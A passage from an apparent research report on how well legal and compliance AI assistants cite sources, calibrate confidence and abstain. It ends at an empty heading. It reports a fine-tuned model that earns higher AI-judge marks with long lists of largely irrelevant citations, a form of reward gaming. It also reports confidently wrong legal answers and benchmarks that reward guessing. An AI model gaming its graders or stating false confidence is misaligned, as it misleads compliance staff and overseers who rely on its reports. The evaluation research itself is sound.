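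The scores of human answers give some support to this explanation. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) lists a contradiction score of 0.260 for human experts, more than three times that of the closed-book Qwen answers. The comparison is rough because the experts and the model answered different questions, but experts are unlikely to contradict the rules more often than a small model working from memory.

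Chasandras and colleagues also showed that a system can score highly in the opposite way, by copying. Their program extracts sentences that state obligations from the retrieved passages and pastes them together. The output often reads badly and may not answer the question, but it scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for the human experts. Their best system that wrote coherent answers scored only 0.639. In the study by Deußer and colleagues, the model with the highest score (0.735) listed obligations at great length, but it also had the highest contradiction score on the ADGM questions.

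The closed-book test covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for a second model, Teuken-7B, compared with 150 in the runs with passages. Teuken's scores were just as close, at 0.662 without passages and 0.673 with them. Deußer and colleagues tested only small models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, that a firm can run on its own hardware, because many financial firms cannot send confidential questions to an outside provider. A stronger model would probably make better use of the passages, but its RePASs score might still rise only slightly. Obligation coverage is at least worth checking separately, since it was the only part of the score that was clearly better for answers written with the rulebook.

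### AI judges and extra citations

Another way to grade answers is to have a language model judge them. Rakhmasari and colleagues did this with 2,138 official questions and answers, 1,868 from the European Banking Authority and 270 from the European Securities and Markets Authority. Banks and other firms ask these regulators how to interpret the rules, and the regulators publish written replies. The researchers had two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Apertus 70B, answer the same questions. The models received the name of the law and some background, but not the text of the law.

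Three other models compared each answer with the official one and rated it from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The answers did well on staying on topic, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.6, but poorly on accuracy, with averages between 1.9 and 2.4. An accuracy rating of 2 means several substantive errors and a partly incorrect conclusion.

Rakhmasari and colleagues then tried to improve a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, by training it further (fine-tuning) on data from 359 questions where all three judges had preferred the same large model's answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the small model to imitate the preferred answers. The other three methods (DPO, Dr. DPO and GRPO) also use worse answers, and train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to them. The researchers tested each version on 100 new questions.

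| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Judges' overall score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.959 | 0.245 | Not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 |

Citation F1 compares the provisions that an answer cites with those in the official reply. If the official reply cites two provisions, an answer that cites one of them and one that is not in the reply has a precision and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is 0.5. If the answer adds three more provisions that are not in the reply, its precision falls to 20% and its F1 to 0.29.

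Supervised fine-tuning produced the highest score from the judges and the lowest citation F1. The judges preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's on 68% of the questions. But accuracy hardly contributed to the improvement. The average accuracy rating rose by 0.02 points, compared with 0.31 for completeness, 0.42 for citation quality and 0.53 for staying on topic.

The judges' instructions help to explain why they gave higher marks for citations that were less often right. Each judge had to give high marks for citations that were specific and correct. Its prompt included the question, the official reply and the answer to be graded, but not the law itself. A model can assess from the answer alone how specific a citation is, but to check whether the cited article supports the claim it needs the article's text, unless the official reply happens to discuss it. A long list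 of precise references can therefore get a good mark even if most of them are irrelevant. Two of the three judges agreed on citation quality barely more than chance would predict (0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though they agreed fairly well on accuracy (0.68).

The training may have made this worse. The same three judges helped choose the training answers and then graded the results, so a model could improve its score by learning whatever these judges rate highly. The large models were also told to cite a specific provision for every substantive claim. A small model that imitates their answers can learn to cite provisions without learning which article to cite.

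One test question was whether a customer who pays by invoice on a credit line must go through strong customer authentication, the extra identity check that EU law requires for many electronic payments. The official answer is yes. The supervised fine-tuned version produced a 415-word answer with seven citations. It stated that the requirement applies when a credit line does not cover the payment, treated the customer's situation as unclear, and tentatively concluded that the check "should be applied". The GRPO version answered correctly in 24 words with one citation. The judges rated the longer answer higher for citation quality.

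Citation F1 is also imperfect, because it counts a citation as wrong if the regulator did not use it, even if the provision is relevant. Rakhmasari and colleagues describe the extra citations as largely hallucinated, but someone would have to read the cited provisions to confirm that. The experiment also used only 100 test questions and a very small model. Still, it is a good reason to distrust an AI judge's assessment of citations when the judge has no access to the law. A company that uses an AI judge should include the text of every cited provision in the judge's prompt.

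### Do required citations help?

The best argument for retrieval is that it lets people trace an answer to its source. This would be worth having even if the answers were no more accurate, so the argument doesn't depend on these scores. A compliance officer who receives an answer with a link to a rule can open the rule and check the answer. If the assistant answers from memory, the officer has to start the research again. Deußer and colleagues conclude that traceability was the main benefit of retrieval in their system.

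Some developers go further and require citations throughout the assistant's answers. Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, built such a system from 298 public documents of the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York. The software splits the documents into passages and records the page each one came from. Llama 3.2 3B then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, with at least one citation in every paragraph. If a citation is missing or in the wrong format, the software makes the model try again. It returns no answer if the model keeps failing or if the search finds nothing similar enough to the question.

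In Shanivendra's human evaluation on 55 questions, the cited text fully supported 94.5% of what was checked and gave no support for 1.8%. These are impressive results for such a small model, but they do not show that requiring citations reduced unsupported claims, because Shanivendra compared the system with ordinary retrieval only in general terms and did not run an ordinary system on the same questions. The percentages match 52 and 1 out of 55, but the system declined to answer some of the 55 questions, so it is unclear what was counted. If the percentages refer to 55 answers, finding one unsupported answer is compatible with a true rate of unsupported answers of up to about 10%. The automatic check covers only a citation's format, so an answer would pass even if the cited text did not support it.

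Ju and Lee provide a better test because they ran the same system with and without a citation requirement. Both versions use the same search, but with the requirement the model must name a rule and then list the claims that come from it, while without it the model writes its answer freely and adds the references. Precision and recall here compare the articles the model cites with those in the answer key.

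| Model | Citation precision, free | Citation precision, required | Citation recall, free | Citation recall, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 40.0% | 57.1% | 51.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 57.0% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 53.6% |

The requirement clearly reduced the share of wrong citations, but it also made both models omit more of the right ones. Ju and Lee consider this a good trade because a missed citation "merely results in an incomplete answer", while an invented one is dangerous. That is debatable in compliance work, where an omitted rule can lead a firm to miss a report. If an assistant cites too many rules, the firm can at least check them.

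A larger model did not remove the problem. Only 52.6% of the articles that Gemini 3.1 Pro cited with ordinary retrieval were in the answer key. The figure was 65.7% with Ju and Lee's full system, but that system also has a better search, so the citation requirement may not explain all of the improvement.

Alrajeh suggests a simpler safeguard, in which software looks up every cited article in the official text before the user sees the answer. This would catch articles that do not exist or are no longer in force. But most of the wrong citations in Alrajeh's test were to real articles on other subjects, so the software would also need to display the text of each article, and someone would need to read it.

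### Larger models on privacy, tax and medicines

There is less evidence about the large models that many companies use, and experts graded the answers in only some of the studies. Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the GDPR with two search methods. Replacing the embedding search with a keyword search reduced the share of answers with a contradicted or unsupported claim from 36.2% to 20.1%. But the share with a contradicted claim rose from 5.3% to 10.7%, so the better search method depends on which error worries a company more.

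Even that result changed on other questions. When Das and colleagues used 71 GDPR questions written by a legal expert, the embedding search did slightly better, with errors in 18.3% of answers compared with 22.5% for the other method. For both methods, 12.7% of answers contained a contradicted claim. Software, rather than the expert, labelled the errors. A company choosing a search method should probably test both on questions from its own staff.

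Omissions also appear in longer compliance documents. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, write data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires before certain risky uses of personal data. The models always listed the main risks and the types of data, but on average they included the mechanisms for complying with the law less than half the time, and some left out how long the organisation may store the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced highly complete documents even from vague instructions, while most of the others needed more detailed instructions. The completeness score depends only on whether each required field is present, so an assessment with the wrong storage period would get the same credit as one with the right period.

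*SteuerLLM* (2026) used real German university exams on subjects such as corporate tax and VAT, and found that training on tax law improved a model's performance more than adding parameters did. This is encouraging for firms that have to run small models themselves. However, Deußer and colleagues found that such training may not carry over to other kinds of law. After fine-tuning on answers about the ADGM rulebooks, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on those rulebooks but lower on Australian case law, where its RePASs fell from 0.642 to 0.581.

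*FDARxBench* (2026) contains more than 17,000 questions about the labels of medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA staff who assess generic drugs helped to decide which questions were relevant and reviewed both the questions and the models' answers. They found that the models persistently failed to base answers on the label and to decline when the label did not contain the answer. These failures occurred even though a drug label is a single document, without the cross-references between documents that made the Korean funding rules difficult to search.

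## Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Few companies can check every answer an assistant gives, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. The assistant's apparent confidence is a useful guide only if its confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. Studies that test this use "confidence" for several different measures.

### Three things called confidence

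Stated confidence is a number or rating that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates "85%" the way it generates any other text, so the number may not come from a calculation of how likely the answer is to be right. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that early models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

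Most users never ask for a numerical confidence estimate and can judge confidence only from the tone of the prose. Tone is hard to measure because readers interpret the same words differently. One compliance officer may take "this probably requires a report" to mean a 60% chance, and another may take it to mean 90%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a phrase like "I believe" as a range of probabilities that readers might infer, rather than as one figure. A hedge can also be attached to the wrong part of an answer, as when the tool at Pinsent Masons hedged about the exact wording of a provision that did not exist.

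Confidence can also mean the probabilities the model calculates as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. "The firm must notify the FCA" and "notification to the FCA is required" mean the same thing, but the probability of that answer is split between them. The method works better when the answer is a single letter or a yes or no. Users of commercial assistants rarely see these probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the probabilities can be accurate when the model's stated number is not, or the reverse.

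### Calibration, worked on ten answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose a compliance team asks an assistant ten questions and requests a confidence figure for each answer, and a specialist finds that seven of the answers are right.

| Question | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
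|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a data breach | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Who must receive the report | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| How long to keep customer records | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Whether staff must declare a gift | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| Whether next year's incident rules already apply | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| Whether a complaint needs a written reply | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| Whether a cloud contract counts as outsourcing | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
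| Who may approve an advertisement | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| Whether an old exemption survives | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| How two overlapping reporting duties fit together | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

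Four of the five answers given at 90% confidence are right, a gap of 10 points. All three at 80% are right, a gap of 20 points. Neither of the two at 60% is right, a gap of 60 points. The ECE is therefore (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.20) + (0.2 × 0.60) = 0.23.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If the team put every answer at 80% or above into one group, that group would have an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 88%. The opposite errors at 80% and 90% would nearly cancel out, and the ECE would fall to 0.13 for the same answers. ECE also doesn't show whether the assistant is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers subtract accuracy from average confidence to find out. Here the difference is 81% − 70%, so the assistant is overconfident by 11 points overall.

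The Brier score needs no groups. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared differences from the stated confidence:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

The last column of the table adds up to 1.69, so the Brier score is 0.169, where lower is better. The one wrong answer at 90% confidence contributes almost half the total. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can also improve its score by getting more answers right.

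### Why good calibration may not find the errors

Suppose another assistant gives the same ten answers but states 70% confidence in each. Since 70% of the answers are right, its ECE is a perfect zero. But a team with time to check only two answers can't use these confidence scores to decide which two to check.

The team needs discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

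The ten answers give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The two wrong answers at 60% rank below all seven right ones, which gives 14 points. The wrong answer at 90% ties with four right ones, which adds half a point each, and ranks above the other three, which adds nothing. The AUROC is 16 ÷ 21, or 0.76.

| | Confidence varies | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0 |
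| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Errors found by checking the two least confident answers | 2 of 3 | 0.6 of 3 on average |

The assistant with the worse ECE is more useful, although relying on its confidence figures would still let through the error about next year's rules. AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If the assistant halved all its confidence figures, its AUROC would stay at 0.76, but answers marked "45%" would have an 80% chance of being right.

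The same split appears in real tests. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a model's confidence, warns that some methods reach a "degenerate near-zero ECE" by making all the scores alike. For one method, AUROC was 0.81 and ECE was 0.40 in one setting. In another, ECE was better, at 0.17, but AUROC was only 0.57, meaning that confidence barely separated success from failure.

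A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for both figures, but may not get either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best general evidence on stated confidence. The preregistered study tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

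Large errors in both directions offset each other in the average. The table compares four of the models on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and on reading questions from a college admission test.

| Model | Puzzles: confidence | Puzzles: accuracy | Reading: confidence | Reading: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
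| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 93% | 99% |
| OpenAI o3 | 82% | 97% | 76% | 98% |

GPT-4o was more confident about the puzzles, most of which it got wrong, than about the reading questions, nearly all of which it got right. A user who relied on that difference to decide which answers to check would have checked the reading answers and missed most of the errors. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on both tasks. There were only 86 puzzles, but a gap of 50 points is far too large to be due to chance.

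Puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test that varies only difficulty. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, asked them to guess the age at death, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. The models' stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the real probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

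In people, psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence drops more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, so a model that is underconfident on easy questions can become overconfident on hard ones. A calibration figure from routine questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on difficult ones, where a company most needs a warning.

Models that reason before answering, as many current assistants do, did much better on the life-expectancy test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But some of them seem to have memorized the life tables. A check of the written reasoning found strong signs of this in about 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but in almost none of Claude Sonnet 4's. The hard-easy effect remained after the researchers removed the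 suspect answers. No published table gives the chance that a compliance answer is right, so 0.94 probably overstates how well these models' confidence would match their accuracy on compliance questions.

One of the six tests resembles checking an answer against a contract. The researchers showed each model a short passage, a question and an answer that they described as the model's own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About half the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, although only 52% of the answers were right. The average for o3 was 54%, and its ECE was 0.02, close to the ideal of zero. A model that gave 54% for every answer would get the same ECE, so this result isn't evidence that o3 could tell the true answers from the false ones.

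Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three models and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token probability of C is close to 1, whether or not C is right.

### Accuracy and calibration across newer models

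More recently, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the exact words of well-known books.

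Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had higher, and therefore worse, scores. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It came out after the Gemini 2.5 models but scored worse than they did, which suggests that a newer version of an assistant is not necessarily better calibrated.

The study's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82.7% of answers right, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, but by a very small margin, since both models' Brier scores round to 0.103. A human volunteer better illustrates the difference between accuracy and calibration. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right, 12 points below Gemini, yet had a Brier score of 0.105. Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy,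 the volunteer must have been much better than Gemini at knowing which answers were doubtful. This is only one person, though, and recalling the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter* has little in common with reading a contract.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. The larger model of a generation consistently scored better than the smaller one, so a firm that switches to a smaller model to save money may get less reliable confidence figures as well as less accurate answers.

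### More confidence in its own answers

Asking an assistant whether it is sure is a natural way to test a doubtful answer, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a problem with this. The study showed six open models the same answer to a multiple-choice question both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message, and each time asked how likely the answer was to be right.

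The models were more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own. The difference averaged 16 points in the probability of the token "true", 18 points in stated percentages, and 27 points when the models chose a label from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

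Calibration was worse for the answers shown as the model's own, so the extra confidence was not a sign of extra knowledge. When a question has four options and only one can be right, a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the researchers presented each option in turn as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 200% and 315%, depending on how they asked. The effect may be smaller for answers that a model really gives, because three of the four options were wrong and a model would not normally have chosen most of them. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options.

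The finding suggests checking an answer in a new conversation instead of asking "are you sure?" in the same one. The user only needs to paste in the question and answer, present the answer as someone else's, and ask how likely it is to be right. In the experiments, this reduced overconfidence but did not remove it.

The same study compared raw models with the versions that developers had trained to follow instructions and chat. On average, the training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and ECE by about 0.16. Qwen3 30B, for example, went from 81% to 83% accuracy while its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14. Turning a raw model into an assistant therefore seems to make its confidence less reliable, possibly because the people and automatic checks that score answers during training give higher scores to confident answers.

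### Confidence in legal answers

*Large Legal Fictions*, the first large study of calibration on legal questions, used models from 2023. It reports an ECE of 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 hallucinated the least of the four but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. All four were overconfident, and calibration was poorer on complex questions and on cases from lower courts. In the paper's first version, the researchers measured confidence by asking each question ten more times and comparing the answers for agreement, so these figures don't describe the confidence the models stated.

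There is little evidence on stated confidence in contract law. The most direct study is *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026). The researchers wrote 60 short cases based on Indian contract law and removed the names and dates so that the models could not simply recognise them. In early 2026 they gave the cases to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI in WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, and asked each one for a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

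Their main measure is the high-confidence error rate:

high-confidence error rate = wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10 ÷ all answers.

In the ten compliance answers above, one wrong answer had a confidence of 90%, so the rate would be 10%.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 50 cases on established law | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Right, 10 cases on amended law | 70% | 60% | 50% |
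| Errors in all 60 cases | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Errors with a confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

The last ten cases are about a 2018 amendment to Indian law that made it much easier to get a court order forcing the other side to carry out a contract. In one, a seller breaks the contract and the buyer hires someone else to complete the deal without warning the seller. The buyer can't recover the cost, because the amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity invented a "7-day cure period" instead. Another case depends on whether the amendment covers older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled on this in 2022 but withdrew the ruling in 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

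The high-confidence error rate is easy to understand and counts the answers most likely to mislead, but it mixes accuracy with confidence because it equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors made with high confidence. If ChatGPT had rated its confidence 10 on all seven of its errors, its high-confidence error rate would have been 11.7%, still below Perplexity's 15.0%. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence of the three systems, at 9.4, but the lowest high-confidence error rate, because it was right more often.

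The share of errors made with high confidence is a better measure of whether confidence scores warn users about errors. It was 4 of 7 for ChatGPT, 9 of 14 for Perplexity and 19 of 19 for Meta AI. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1. If that average covers all 60 cases, its right answers averaged at most about 9.2 and its wrong ones at least 9. Its confidence score was therefore almost useless for finding its errors.

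The prompt may have inflated the confidence scores, as John and colleagues accept. It told each system to act as a "Senior Jurist", equivalent to a judge of India's Supreme Court, and to give "a definitive verdict". That instruction was also a poor fit for the case on the withdrawn ruling, where they expected a reliable system to report that the law was uncertain, although a system could still have signalled uncertainty with a low score. Few users would write such a prompt, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary questions.

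The claim that amended law caused the drop in accuracy is weaker still. It rests on ten cases, and seven right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 35% and 93%. Accuracy had also been falling before the amended cases began. On the ten cases just before them, about damages and contract terms, the three systems scored 80%, 70% and 60%, and each got only one fewer case right on the amended law. The later cases may have been harder. If the researchers ran all 60 in one conversation, its length may also have lowered accuracy. Meta AI made up 30 more cases after the last one, which suggests that at least its cases ran in sequence.

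John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered several fabricated citations rated how often they check AI citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The researchers suggest that a bad experience teaches students to check, but it is at least as plausible that students who check more find more fakes.

In a pilot test by Demir, a GPT-6 model also stated high confidence in wrong answers, averaging 0.91 when it picked a legal holding even though none of the options was correct.

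### When qualified statements become flat ones

An assistant can also sound too sure by leaving out whose view it is reporting. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested for this kind of error with journalists in mind, but nearly half of the 300 items they used were legal documents. All 300 were about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, supplying 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100, so there were 40 answers in total.

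Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15 answers) for NotebookLM, which cites passages for its claims. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance.

The assistants typically erred by stating other people's views without attribution. They presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers, and repeated a concern quoted in a news article as their own assertion. Even when they hedged with "is seen as", they did not say who held that view. They also described documents in ways the text did not support, such as "intended for legal practitioners". Hagar and colleagues conclude that the tools overinterpret rather than invent, although they also found several made-up quotations.

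The study gives no separate rate for lost attributions, and one person labelled all the answers, so it shows that the error happens but not how often. The error would matter a great deal in legal work, and not only when an assistant presents guidance as a binding rule. In a contract dispute, for example, a supplier's letter might claim that the agreement has renewed, and an assistant summarising the file might report the renewal as a fact. A reader who checked only that the letter mentions renewal would not notice that the assistant had dropped the attribution to the supplier.

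Developers can try to match an answer's tone to the evidence. Yeh and colleagues estimate how likely an answer is to be right, look up hedging phrases that convey that probability, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on general questions. But language models, rather than people, judged what probability each phrase conveys, and the hedging can only be as accurate as the initial estimate. The method also would not restore a missing attribution, since "the agreement has probably renewed" still omits that this is the supplier's claim.

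### Do models know what they know?

The main argument for relying on a model's confidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). The paper reports that large models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions and could judge their own open-ended answers fairly well. Both abilities improved with model size. If these results hold for legal questions, a firm could largely rely on confident answers and check the rest.

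The result is sound, but the test conditions differ from a compliance officer's. The good calibration was in the models' internal probabilities, not in a number written in a reply. Calibration was best when the question listed lettered options and the prompt included several worked examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration, which is a serious limit for contract work, where "no related clause" is often the right answer. Most of the models were also raw. A version trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated, although a simple adjustment to its probabilities largely fixed this.

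Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were good on the kind of question used in training but poorly calibrated on new kinds. A model trained on trivia could still predict to some extent which mathematics problems it would solve, but its percentages were unreliable. Regulatory questions are probably a new kind for most models.

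Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests, including a collection of legal tasks, and compared the replies with the models' actual results. The models mostly agreed on which questions were hard. On questions where they did not all agree, confidence had almost no relation to performance. A model's reply predicted another model's success about as well as its own.

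If this is right, stated confidence separates very easy questions from nearly impossible ones, which a lawyer can usually do unaided, but is little help with questions in between. However, Moran and Whiting allowed only yes or no, and they did not ask how likely a finished answer was to be right. On the legal tasks, they asked models to judge their ability only before answering. On the other five tests, they also asked models that had answered correctly whether they could have done so without the extra context. A model that rates a finished answer can draw on its own reasoning, and the results of Michael and colleagues suggest that this helps. Moran and Whiting's finding is therefore stronger evidence against a model's judgements of its own ability than against its ratings of particular answers.

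Recently changed rules are a hard case for any of these methods. If a model has trained on thousands of documents that state the old rule and a handful that state the new one, it will give the old answer a high probability, with no sign that the rule is out of date. Supplying the current text should help more than asking for a confidence figure. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's predicted chance of knowing an answer rose when the prompt included a relevant source. But an outdated rule is also a relevant source, so including one would probably raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

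A company that wants to use confidence figures can test them on its own questions, using answers that a specialist has checked. A hundred answers at a stated 90% would be enough to estimate their true accuracy to within about six percentage points, but ten would show very little. The company should also calculate the AUROC for the difficult questions alone. Otherwise an assistant could score well just by reporting lower confidence about last month's amendment than about the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, even if its figures didn't help the company decide which answers about the amendment to check.

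## When the assistant should decline to answer

If an assistant's confidence in an answer is low, the assistant or the software around it can withhold the answer and send the question to a person. Researchers call this abstention, and the term also covers replies such as "the contract does not say". *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard measures to describe systems that abstain. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Declining more questions lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if the system tends to decline the questions it would have got wrong.

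### What a refusal can mean

A bare "I cannot answer that" is not much help, because the user's next step depends on the reason.

| Reply | What it means | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The document does not say" | The assistant had the whole text, and the point is not in it | Find out what the law provides when a contract is silent |
| "I could not find it" | The search returned nothing that answers the question | Search again or ask a specialist |
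| "The law is unsettled" | The sources conflict or leave the point open | Take advice, or act in a way that is safe on either view |

"The document does not say" is itself an answer and can be false, as it was for 7.1% of the clauses that GPT-4.1 should have found in *ContractEval*. It is appropriate only if the software put the whole document in the prompt, since a search may have missed the relevant passage. A compliance officer who reads "no reporting duty found" as "no reporting duty" may fail to file a report that the law requires. Developers could reduce this risk by having the software choose the wording based on its record of what it put in the prompt.

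"The law is unsettled" is a claim about the law, so it needs sources as much as any other. Lexis+ AI gave this kind of reply about an employment test that a recent appeal decision had settled.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each can reliably answer 60 of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One declines to answer when it is unsure, and the other always guesses.

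| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | 60 | −20 |

If a test does not penalize wrong answers, a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they tend to produce models that guess.

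The paper also explains why models make false statements even before any of this testing. In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns in text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. The researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, a well-calibrated raw model will hallucinate on such facts at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Article numbers in an obscure law are probably similar, because knowing that an article covers data breaches doesn't help a model predict its number. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

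Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, includes an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a safeguard that has the model answer twice and decline if the answers are inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only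 at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not show that new scoring rules would lead developers to train more cautious models. It also shows that stating the penalty is not enough by itself. The four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

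### When a stated threshold has no effect

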